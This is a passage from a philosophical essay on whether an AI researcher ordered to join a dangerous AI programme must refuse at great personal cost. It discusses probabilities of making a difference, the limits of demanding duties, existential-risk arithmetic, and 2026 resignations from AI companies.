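If exactly 300 people sign, the programme stops only if they all keep their word. Each of them then has a *d* of one in 20, so if one backs out and the others don't, she adds 400 million expected deaths. Scheffler's formula would therefore require her to accept execution even with a weight of 100 million. Her refusal also spares every other person a 5% risk of death, which is far too large to dismiss as an irrelevant complaint. If 400 people sign, however, any one of them could back out without changing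 the result, and so many may do so for that reason that fewer than 300 remain.

The government would also respond, perhaps by making the pledge a crime or by offering a few of the signatories a fortune to withdraw. The signatories also have to believe that the others mean it, which is hard to establish when keeping the pledge means ten years in prison.

### Tiny chances of saving everyone

Without a pledge, *d* may be tiny but not zero. Some philosophers would let the researcher ignore it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this *discounting* and notes that it solves many stubborn problems. For example, unless an absolutist about killing may ignore very small chances, he seems to have to forbid driving, because any trip might kill someone. Discounting also lets us dismiss absurd threats. If a stranger says he will kill 10^30 people by magic unless you hand over your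 wallet, even a one-in-10^20 chance that he is telling the truth gives ten billion expected deaths, but nobody thinks you have to pay.

It is harder to say which chances are small enough to ignore. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Bradley Monton, who defends discounting in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019), puts his own limit at about one in two quadrillion.

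Monton's limit makes almost no difference to the researcher if we count only people now alive. At that probability, a chance of saving all eight billion prevents about four millionths of an expected death, which is too little to justify requiring anyone to go to prison, even without the limit. The limit matters only if we also count future people, and even Mogensen's 10^16 future lives come to just five expected deaths. Buffon's limit would matter much more, because it would let her ignore a *d* of one in 20,000.

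Parfit gave a reason to reject a limit as high as Buffon's. Even if it is irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, Parfit (1981) says in *Correspondence* that most of us don't believe a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. According to notes on his book in *Parfit Reasons and persons*, he later added that tiny chances also matter when they recur many times. If a reactor had a million parts, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing that accident, the accident would be more likely than not, but an engineer who ignored each part's chance separately would overlook this.

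Buffon's limit has the same fault when applied to refusals. If *d* is one in 20,000 for each of the 1,000 specialists, the limit lets each of them ignore it, although together they could cut the risk by 5 percentage points.

It is also unclear which probability the researcher is supposed to ignore. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, her refusal lowers it to 9.995%, and neither figure is tiny. She gets a tiny probability only if she asks how likely it is that exactly 299 colleagues will refuse. But if every number of refusers is equally likely, each has a one in 1,000 chance. A rule to ignore chances below one in 500 would then require her to ignore every possible number, including the one that turns out to be correct.

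People who refuse to discount small probabilities also face a problem. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a series of trades, each of which offers a much larger gain for a slightly lower chance of getting it. For example, you could save one stranger for certain or accept a 75% chance of saving two. You can then keep doubling the number saved, giving up a quarter of your remaining chance each time. After 33 trades, you have about a one-in-13,000 chance of saving everyone alive.

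If it is always better to accept a very slight drop in probability for a much larger gain, then repeating such trades leads to the conclusion that you should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this implication *reckless*. A *timid* theory instead permits people at some point to turn down a gain of any size to avoid a very slight drop in probability. The only alternative to both is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Discounting small probabilities is a timid view, and it looks strange near the cutoff, where a tiny drop in probability can make eight billion lives stop counting.

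Timidity seems to me the lesser evil when the probabilities are as small as Monton's, but it doesn't help the researcher when the probability is one in 20,000. Her better defence is that she seldom has the evidence to tell a *d* of one in 20,000 from a *d* of zero. The size of the catastrophe makes that evidence worth looking for but can't replace it.

### People who left in 2026

Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes spending months trying to prevent a deal that would allow the military to use Google's models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he concentrated on one of them, Google's chief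 scientist Jeff Dean.

The calculation uses the same *d* for every specialist, but if Turner is right, *d* varies among real specialists. A star's departure might do what the departure of 300 ordinary engineers could not, and an ordinary engineer's *d* might be close to zero even if many colleagues leave with him.

Turner also saw why a large coalition could fail. Google might offer the coalition's more senior members retention bonuses of $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed, would doubt that leaving on their own could achieve anything, and would stay. He therefore wanted Dean to threaten to leave, and gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to show Dean that the staff would support him. As far as Turner can tell, Dean never made the threat.

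Google signed, and Turner resigned. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and wrote that he was unemployed. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Google says it still opposes the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and in domestic mass surveillance. Turner says these commitments aren't binding. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* reports that Mayrhofer told colleagues his resignation had become "unavoidable".

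Dean left Google in August after 27 years. Turner welcomed the departure but noted that no public evidence connects it with the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that the leadership changes came with a call to "accelerate all this work", so even losing someone so prominent did not lead Google to announce a slowdown.

The campaign may have achieved something before anybody resigned. Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report that this made some officials worry that Google might later back out of a deal.

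Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted far more attention. He had worked on training AI models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, put the number of views of his announcement at 140 million and remarked on the wealth he was giving up. Neither Hubinger nor Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, resigned with him, though Nolan reports that both publicly confirmed some of what he had said.

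At the beginning of October, David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI, where he led the work on the safety reports that accompany new products. He wrote that he wanted to "help more people understand the risks I saw", as quoted by the Hungarian news site 444 (2026). He thinks AI companies rush from one launch to the next and need a different culture more than any single new rule. That culture would include several layers of protection and lessons from nuclear power and aviation. It is too early to say whether his essay will change anything.

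None of these people faced prison. They and the reporters describe giving up pay and position, so their example can't show whether anyone must accept prison or death. Their example is some evidence about premise 1. No company is known to have stopped a programme because one of them left, but two of them reached audiences that safety researchers seldom reach, and public opinion could take years to affect what governments allow.

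### The case for staying

Many people at AI companies share these worries and stay, for much the same reason that the older chemist gave George. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe no rival would act as responsibly. Alberto describes what could happen if the worried people went. The ones who remained would be those who most want to build superhuman AI, and with nobody left to slow them down they would get there sooner. (He goes on to predict, half in jest, that the enthusiasts will eventually go home too, since it would all happen without them.)

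Some of this year's events support the argument. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Nolan counts more than 1,300, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. According to 444, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model after internal tests revealed safety problems, and someone had to be at the company to run those tests.

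Turner isn't persuaded by the argument, often made by people at Google DeepMind, that they stay to keep their influence. He points out that the Pentagon deal contained no binding limits even though several senior people at the company had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. He asks when they would ever win a binding limit if they couldn't win one then. He also thinks that by staying they taught everyone who deals with them to expect no action even when someone crosses their clearest red line, which will make their next promise less credible.

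He accepts that one company's restraint may achieve little. He asked NDTV how long it would be, if OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped, before another company came along that saw no need to slow down. He proposes coordination within the United States and then with China, which a resignation can encourage but not replace.

The researcher can also count the programme's loss of a careful person if she refuses. Suppose her absence raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million if the programme continues. Refusing then lowers the risk on balance only if her chance of being decisive is more than about one in 50,000. If every number of refusers is equally likely, her chance is well above that. If she is 99% sure that each colleague has only a 1% chance of refusing, her chance is too low. Refusing seemed to avert 4,000 expected deaths before she counted the loss, but it now adds about 4,000.

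The argument for staying works only if she would make the programme safer. A tester might do that, but the government wants her to make the system more capable, and worrying about the work would not make it safer. She would have to work more slowly than her replacement, as George might have done, or argue for precautions that her replacement would neglect, and keep this up for years among people who are paid to work fast.

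She needs to know what her colleagues would do, whether she joins or refuses. She can find out only by asking them, but a government that executes people for refusing may well punish her for asking.

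## Whether duties that grow with the stakes have any limit

Suppose the researcher does find out what her colleagues would do, and concludes that refusing would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. On the five-premise argument, she may have a duty to spend ten years in prison to avert 8,000 expected deaths. Some people can accept that, but the same reasoning applies to people who have never been involved in an AI programme.

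A dentist, for example, could close her practice and campaign full-time for a treaty against dangerous AI programmes. Suppose each year of campaigning would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million, averting 800 expected deaths. The researcher averts as many for each year she spends in prison, and campaigning is surely easier to bear than prison. So if the researcher has a duty to go to prison, the dentist seems to have a duty to close her practice. After that year, the same argument gives her a duty to campaign for another, and so on until she is too old to continue.

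Critics of stakes-scaling can use such cases as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a claim by showing that it has unbelievable consequences. If the danger to others can oblige people to go to prison, a greater danger can oblige them to die, or to devote every year of their lives to preventing it. This duty would fall on anyone who can make a catastrophe even slightly less likely. But hardly anyone believes that dentists do wrong by filling teeth instead of working to prevent catastrophes. The critics conclude that duties do not grow with the stakes in this way.

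Someone who thinks the researcher must refuse can either accept the conclusion about the dentist or look for a limit on duty that spares the dentist but not the researcher. A limit that spares both would fit common sense, but it would also allow the researcher to join.

### Three complaints about demanding duties

People who call a duty too demanding may mean that a single act requires too much sacrifice, that the sacrifices add up to too much over a lifetime, or that the duty leaves them no life of their own.

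The researcher who faces execution for refusing can object that this single act would require their life. That objection can't be decisive by itself, because a woman who will die without a stranger's antidote still may not stab him to get it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Care and demandingness*, thinks people object most strongly to a different kind of duty, one that takes over everything they do.

The dentist objects to how much is asked of her in total. It may be reasonable to ask her to campaign for a year, but forty years would use up her career. The researcher could make the same objection if the government released her after ten years and then ordered her to join again.

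People can also lose a life of their own without giving up much time or money. Suppose a translator speaks a rare language that governments need whenever they negotiate about AI. They call her only twice a year, but she must always be ready to leave, so she can't promise to look after a friend's children or enrol for a degree. A review of Tim Mulgan's *The Demands of Consequentialism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point, that if the duty to help people in need follows circumstances too closely, the only reasonable plan is to stay ready for it. Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* imagines a "Morality Reduced Weekend" that would give people some relief even if they sacrificed just as much overall. Such a weekend would help the translator but not the researcher in her cell.

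### The case for accepting the conclusion

Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for very demanding duties in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). He argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Most people agree that we should muddy our clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer adds that it makes no difference how far away the victims are or how many other people could help them. Ten years in prison is not comparable to 8,000 deaths. So on this principle, if a small chance of saving everyone counts as much as saving 8,000 people for certain, the researcher must refuse and the dentist must campaign.

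Act consequentialism reaches the same verdict more directly. As Kagan states the view, there is no limit to the sacrifices that morality can require. If the researcher's death would have the best expected results, she must die. Nothing is supererogatory on this view, because duty already requires the best act available. Urmson's soldier did his duty by jumping on the grenade, unless his death did more harm than good, in which case he acted wrongly.

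Kagan (1989), in *The limits of morality*, admits that such demands seem outrageous and that we all fail to meet them. He calls the claim "deeply counterintuitive. But it is true." He doesn't think outrage is a good enough reason to reject it. He complains that most moral philosophers introduce permissions to do less than the best without defending them. He argues that a successful defence would have to rely on the sacrifice that acting well requires, and he rejects each version of that defence he considers. One problem, raised earlier, is that a permission based only on avoiding sacrifice would also let people harm others for their own gain.

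Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, goes further and argues that our intuitions about demandingness have unreliable causes. A comfortable person might feel that giving away half her income is too much to ask only because none of her neighbours do it. If Braddock is right, we can't refute stakes-scaling by pointing out how absurd the dentist's duty seems. But Singer's argument also starts from an intuition, about the pond, so his side would have to show that its own intuitions have more reliable causes.

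Carlsmith finds it odd to treat the burden a claim would place on us as evidence against it. A big storm is no less likely because it would force us to cancel a canoe trip we have planned for months. Carlsmith thinks the nature of morality determines whether a longer prison sentence makes it less likely that the researcher has a duty to refuse. If morality is a set of rules for living together, its demands resemble taxes, and there is good reason not to set taxes so high that too few people pay. If it grows out of caring about what happens to people, nothing guarantees that its demands will be modest.

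Rejecting consequentialism may not free the dentist from a duty to campaign either. W. D. Ross, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises. But he also thought people must do the most good they can whenever this violates none of those duties. The dentist can close her practice to campaign without killing, lying or breaking a promise, so Ross's view would oblige her to do it too.

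Sobel challenges the demandingness objection itself. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die unless he gives her one. A morality that requires him to give it demands a lot of him, but one that lets him keep it leaves Sally to die, which is worse for her than losing a kidney is for him. Sobel argues that we call only the first morality demanding because we already assume that the costs people must bear to help others matter more than the costs that fall on people whom nobody helps. In his view, this assumption, rather than the size of Joe's sacrifice, separates us from consequentialists, and it needs its own defence, though he doesn't claim it is false. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel stands by this argument and asks critics of consequentialism to explain which costs count as especially demanding and why.

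If we spare the researcher this sacrifice, other people are left with the 8,000 expected deaths. But she can reply that nobody else is in Sally's position, because each of them loses so little when she joins. Sobel points out that a sacrifice may help each of many people less than it harms the person who makes it. He thinks anyone who relies on this needs an independent reason to treat many small benefits differently from one large one. Limited aggregation is meant to supply such a reason. Sobel's point is therefore much stronger against someone who takes a job at the factory whose fumes will kill about 8,000 people than against someone who joins the AI programme.

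Mogensen has another answer to Sobel's argument, which works best when consequentialism tells the rich to help the poor, whose burdens are heavier. If the far future matters most, consequentialism may instead tell the rich to neglect today's poor and reduce the risk of extinction. The poor then bear a heavy cost, while people who are never born can't complain that we did nothing. Mogensen had been especially impressed by the point about costs to people whom nobody helps, and he now finds utilitarianism less plausible without it. But his answer doesn't reduce what the researcher owes to people who are already alive, since they could die if she joins.

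### Doing one's fair share

Singer thinks the number of other people who could help doesn't change what we must do. Liam Murphy disagrees and thinks nobody has to sacrifice more to help others than they would have to if everyone did their part from now on.

The programme with 1,000 specialists has to stop if 300 of them refuse. If all the specialists did their part, they could draw lots to choose the 300. Each specialist's share would then be a 30% chance of ten years in prison, or three years on average, so the researcher could not have a duty to serve ten years on her own. Her share would be smaller still if the government released everyone once the programme stopped. If the officials also did their part, they would never order anyone to join, and nobody would go to prison.

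So under Murphy's limit, the researcher has to sacrifice very little when other people behave badly, because things would have gone so well if they had behaved properly. The dentist's share is also tiny, perhaps one afternoon of campaigning a year.

The limit also seems too lenient in simpler cases. Suppose two children are drowning in a pond, and you and a stranger could each save one and only get your clothes wet. The stranger walks away. Most people would say you must now save both, although your share was only one. According to Mogensen, Murphy's reason for the limit is that people who neglect their duty are still responsible for it, so the rest of us need not treat them like a force of nature and make up for their failure. You could reasonably complain to the stranger on these grounds, but the second child would still drown if you saved only one.

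Murphy's limit covers duties to help, so it doesn't permit the researcher to endanger people because her colleagues are doing so.

Mogensen thinks that asking people to do only their fair share doesn't make the duty less demanding once the far future counts. He uses a simple economic model in which all generations are the same size and everyone within a generation is equally rich. Savings earn 4%, there is a 0.1% chance of extinction in each period, and an extra 1% of income is worth the same to rich and poor. To do the most good over time, each generation would have to save about 97.5% of what it produced. Some economists object that the model leaves out other sources of growth, and that including them would lower the figure substantially. But James Mirrlees, who tried to make such models more realistic, still arrived at savings of up to 50%.

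In this model, people have to give up the most when everybody complies. Our savings benefit the distant future only if later generations go on saving, so we would have much less reason to save if our grandchildren were going to spend everything. Similarly, we have more reason to protect humanity from AI now if later generations will be careful with the dangers they face.

This changes what Murphy's limit implies for the researcher. When only the present mattered, her share of the burden included no prison. But if she would have to live on a small fraction of her income in a world where everyone did their part, she could be required to give up a great deal, and ten years in prison might not exceed the limit.

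Perhaps our share should be smaller because earlier generations neglected theirs by saving too little and building nuclear weapons. Mogensen replies that Murphy's reason for the limit doesn't apply to the dead. A colleague who has joined the programme can still change her mind and refuse, but nobody who died in 1950 can do anything about nuclear weapons.

### A limit on the total

As Sobel notes, Garrett Cullity stresses the difference between complying with a demanding morality once and complying again and again. In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), which discusses our duties to the poor, Cullity says it matters to help people partly because this lets them have friendships and projects. If those are good enough reasons to help, it can't be wrong for the helpers to have friendships and projects too. This would explain why the dentist need not campaign until she retires.

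The philosopher Brad Hooker proposes a limit on the total sacrifice a person must make to help others. He says people should help those in greater need even if this adds up to a significant sacrifice over time, but that the sacrifice "is to be assessed aggregately not iteratively". The dentist can therefore count the years she has already given when she decides whether to give another.

A limit like this may excuse the researcher while the dentist still has to campaign. Suppose nobody has to give up more than a tenth of what they would lose by dying. If ten years in prison is a fifth as bad as death, the researcher may join, because she can't serve half a sentence. The dentist can give up one year at a time, so she would have to campaign for five years even if each were as bad as a year in prison. If the limit were a quarter instead, the researcher would have to go to prison but not accept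 execution, and the dentist could go back to her practice after about twelve years. That seems more believable than a duty without limit, although the dentist would still have to give up far more than most people would ask of her.

Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, presses an objection, taken from Robert Noggle, to limiting the total sacrifice that morality can require of a person. Alice has already reached the limit when she passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning. She could save him by getting her clothes muddy, but the limit permits her to walk on and still congratulate herself on her generosity. Similarly, if the researcher had served ten years in prison for refusing to join, the limit would permit him to leave the child to drown after his release.

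Hooker accepts that letting people refuse to do more after a certain point can seem mean, but he can't see how else morality's demands could have a limit. Woollard thinks they can have one without such a point, if we stop treating every chance to save a life as the same kind of case.

### The person on the spot

Woollard illustrates the difference with a case from Peter Unger. Bob is 70 and has put nearly all his savings into a vintage Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway trolley is heading for a child. Bob can divert it onto a side track, where it will destroy the car and leave him poor for the rest of his life. Most people think he must do it, but few would say he must give his life savings to famine relief.

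Woollard therefore distinguishes two duties. Everyone must contribute regularly to relieving ongoing need, and people who are personally involved in a crisis must make substantial sacrifices. Personal involvement depends on such things as being close by, having met the victim and being the only person who can help. Woollard thinks these features matter only as a way to pick out a small number of cases, so that people's bodies and belongings remain mostly their own. They suit that purpose because they make the victim's need stand out to the person who could help. Alice must save the child however much she has given to charity. But if she kept meeting drowning children, she might eventually be able to say she had done enough.

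The dentist isn't personally involved in any crisis, so on this view she owes only regular contributions. The researcher's duty is less clear. She has seen the plans, and the government has ordered her in particular to join, but she is only one of many people who could refuse, and the people she might save are mostly strangers. Her position would be much more like Bob's if she alone had proof that the programme's leaders had faked their safety tests, and publishing it would probably stop the launch. She might then have a duty to publish even if it meant going to prison, though the dentist could still continue her ordinary work.

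The kind of loss a researcher faces may also matter. Woollard thinks Bob's duty is so strong partly because his car contributes to the problem. If it weren't on the side track, he would have no reason not to divert the trolley. A researcher who owns valuable shares in a company building a dangerous system is in a similar position, since she would lose money by stopping the work only because she profits from it. Prison is different, because she would want to stay out of it whether or not the programme existed.

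Frances Kamm's work, which Woollard discusses, suggests why it may not be absurd to require someone to give up more for one child than for all of humanity. A person may have to make great sacrifices to save A but not to save B, and still be permitted to save B if she can't save both. So the researcher might have to sacrifice more for a child drowning in front of her than for the eight billion, but still be free to save the eight billion if she had to choose.

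Being the only person who can help could mean being the only one able to help or the only one willing. When all her colleagues have joined, the researcher may be the only one willing to refuse, although 999 others are able to. If only ability counts, she can excuse herself by pointing to colleagues who could help but never will. If willingness counts, her duty becomes heavier because they are selfish, which Murphy wanted to avoid.

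### Duties only in emergencies

Another way to protect the dentist is to limit duties of extreme sacrifice to emergencies. Scheffler thinks that when conditions are favourable, people may morally do broadly as they please. Some defenders of consequentialism use a similar idea. Elizabeth Ashford thinks morality is so demanding because the world is in a constant emergency, in which the well-off can always help people in desperate need. Peter Railton likewise attributes the demands to the state of the world rather than the theory, and thinks consequentialism would disrupt people's lives much less if wealth were shared more fairly and governments were less repressive.

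Mogensen's savings model counts against this defence. The people in the model are equally rich and face no crisis, but consequentialism still requires them to save almost everything, because savings can do so much good over many generations. That seems more like good fortune than an emergency. And since the same rate of saving is best for every generation, none can expect the demand to ease.

That is a problem for Ashford and Railton, but not for someone who rejects consequentialism and holds that people have extreme duties only in emergencies. On this view, people in the model would be free to spend their money. The researcher would still have to refuse if the danger from AI counts as an emergency, as it may if Irving is right that what people do in the next two to ten years will settle the outcome. The dentist would be in the same emergency, so she might have to campaign for some of those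 years, as civilians had to change their lives during the war. Afterwards she could go back to her practice.

This limit protects people only if emergencies end. Carlsmith points out that global poverty and the world's other problems could count as an ongoing emergency. If AI remains a threat to humanity for a century, a duty reserved for emergencies could take up the dentist's whole life.

### A code that nearly everyone could learn

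Hooker's limit on total sacrifice is part of his *rule consequentialism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), a rule consequentialist chooses rules for their good consequences and uses those rules to determine which acts are wrong. On Hooker's version, the right code is the one that would have the best expected results for people's well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation took it to heart. Those results include the burdens of getting people to accept the code.

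A rule requiring everyone to devote their lives to preventing catastrophes would be extremely hard to teach, because people care so much about their own families and projects. Hooker's code would therefore not include it, so the dentist may keep her practice.

But a rule against helping to build anything likely to kill everyone, even when refusing means prison, seems to pass Hooker's test. If nine in ten of the 1,000 specialists took it to heart, about 900 would refuse and the programme would stop. A government that expected this would seldom give the order, so hardly anyone would go to prison, and most people would never have to apply the rule. If the rule does pass, the researcher has a duty to refuse and the dentist has no duty to campaign, which is the result that supporters of a duty to refuse wanted.

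This duty wouldn't depend on how much difference the researcher makes, because Hooker asks what would happen if nearly everyone accepted the rule. That is an advantage when *d* is impossible to estimate, but she may also go to prison without achieving anything, because her actual colleagues may never have heard of the rule and the government may replace her with someone more reckless.

Hooker's code has a *disaster clause*, which requires people to break the ordinary rules when keeping them would lead to disaster. If the researcher has good evidence that refusing would make a catastrophe more likely, the clause might require her to join. Her effect on the outcome would then matter after all, at least when refusing would make things much worse.

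The clause also brings back the dentist's problem, because people die of poverty all the time and their deaths are disasters. This is why Hooker limits the total that people must sacrifice. But Woollard reports in a footnote that he makes an exception, requiring extreme self-sacrifice when it is the only way to achieve some good "on the order of the saving of a significant proportion of humanity". If the only detonator that could stop a bomb from killing everyone were inside Janik, Hooker's exception would apply to him. It isn't clear that it applies to the researcher, because her refusal is not the only way to prevent the catastrophe and has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity.

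Woollard thinks that what counts as a disaster must depend on what preventing it would involve. Suppose John can save a Londoner from a year of torture only by both lying to Harriet and undergoing three months of torture himself. The Londoner's torture is bad enough to permit the lie but may not be bad enough to oblige John to suffer. The case supports people who deny that prerogatives give way whenever constraints do.

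She also doubts that the best code would say exactly how many people must be in danger. A rule that permitted a lie to save a given number of people from torture, but not to save one fewer, would be very hard to teach, because the two cases look almost the same. She expects some cases to be neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden, and thinks regret may suit them better than blame.

### How much is at stake

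The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the far future gives people much weaker duties than these numbers suggest. His *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, because humanity will probably not last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries. At 20%, removing all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries would raise the value of the future from four centuries to five. In this model, reducing the risk in one century can never be worth more than one extra century of human life.

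So people who think humanity is in great danger have *less* reason to expect a vast benefit from surviving this one. Thorstad finds this holds even if later centuries are better than ours. If the value of a century grows steadily, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only half that century's value when the risk is 20%.

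Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that all those people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century, a huge change that nobody alive today is in a position to bring about.

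This greatly changes the value of the researcher's refusal. If *d* is one in a million and 10^16 future lives depend on it, her refusal is worth ten billion lives. Suppose instead that the total risk is 20% in every century and that about eight billion people live in each. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one, which amounts to 40 billion lives. Her refusal is then worth 40,000 lives. With *M* at 1,000, she would have to accept execution once *d* passed one in 40 million, rather than one in 10 trillion.

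Thorstad's reply therefore removes the duty to die for absurdly small reductions in risk. But it leaves the 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so the researcher still has a duty to accept prison and the dentist still has a duty to campaign. He thinks that if the risk of extinction is high, consequentialists may do better to spend their money on people alive today. That would revive the older complaint that consequentialists must give most of their money away. He quotes an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life, so a dentist who could spare $50,000 a year would have to give it, and would save ten people every year.

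Supporters of the larger numbers can reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but one in 10,000 in every later one, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one, and the researcher's refusal is worth 80 million lives. Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary, a view he calls the *time of perils hypothesis*. One argument for it is that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he thinks technology causes most of the risk, and technology meant to make us safer can be dangerous too. Another is that people will settle other planets. He agrees that this would protect humanity from asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

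The limits on duty also depend on how long the danger lasts. The stakes can be enormous if the danger is brief, but a duty that applies only in emergencies will eventually end. If the danger lasts for many centuries, such a duty may never end, but much less of the future depends on what one generation does.

### Keeping the duty and softening its force

Carlsmith observes that utilitarians who think people must make enormous sacrifices usually don't want to blame or punish everyone who makes smaller ones. He writes this weaker sense of duty as "obligatory*" and suggests that utilitarians who use it may have changed the topic.

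Duties that grow with the stakes need not have a limit in the researcher's case. Like the witness whom a gang has threatened, she can act wrongly and still have an excuse. She would lose that excuse, and we would blame her, if she joined for a large bonus and nobody had threatened her.

The dentist has no such excuse, because nobody is threatening her and she could close her practice next month. If we would still never blame her, or anyone else who leads an ordinary life, it is hard to see what calling her life wrong adds to saying that campaigning would be better. Stephen Darwall, whom Sobel discusses, thinks this is the real point of the demandingness objection, since act consequentialism sets a standard higher than what people can reasonably demand of each other. Someone who separates duty from blame can still say that the dentist acts wrongly. That answers the question, but it means nobody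 may hold her to her duty.

Alastair Norcross defends *scalar* consequentialism, on which acts are only better or worse than one another, not right or wrong. Refusing in public may be better than refusing quietly, and refusing quietly may be better than joining, but duty doesn't begin at any point on this scale. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether the researcher must refuse. It is also a mistake to call refusal supererogatory, because that implies she is permitted to join.

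This replaces the question instead of answering it, and Norcross may not avoid the original question himself. *Is Norcross right about right?*, a journal article on his book *Morality by Degrees*, argues that he seems to end up with the kind of account of right that scalar consequentialism excludes. Someone might want such an account if, for example, 300 specialists had pledged to refuse and one of them wanted to back out. The others would want to know whether they could hold her to her pledge, not only that keeping it would be better.

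Carlsmith would rather ask what a person would choose if she saw clearly what was at stake and cared about it. Someone whose true love is waiting at the top of a mountain can ask whether love is worth the climb, and set off gladly if it is, without thinking love any less valuable because the climb is exhausting. The researcher could think about prison in the same way, trying to vividly imagine both the ten years and the danger to everyone else without assuming in advance which matters more to her.

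He doesn't think this will always lead people to make the larger sacrifice. He warns against seizing on a compelling argument and doing something extreme, especially when the act demands a large sacrifice, is unusual and hard to reverse, and when it is unclear how it would help. Going to prison because of a *d* she can only guess at is that kind of act. He also worries about people prone to guilt who use such arguments to coerce themselves.

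Carlsmith's question may well be more useful to the researcher than asking where her duty ends. But suppose a colleague asks himself the same question, sees the danger just as clearly, and finds that he cares more about his own liberty. The question gives him no reason to refuse, yet the people he helps to endanger could still ask what right he had to join.
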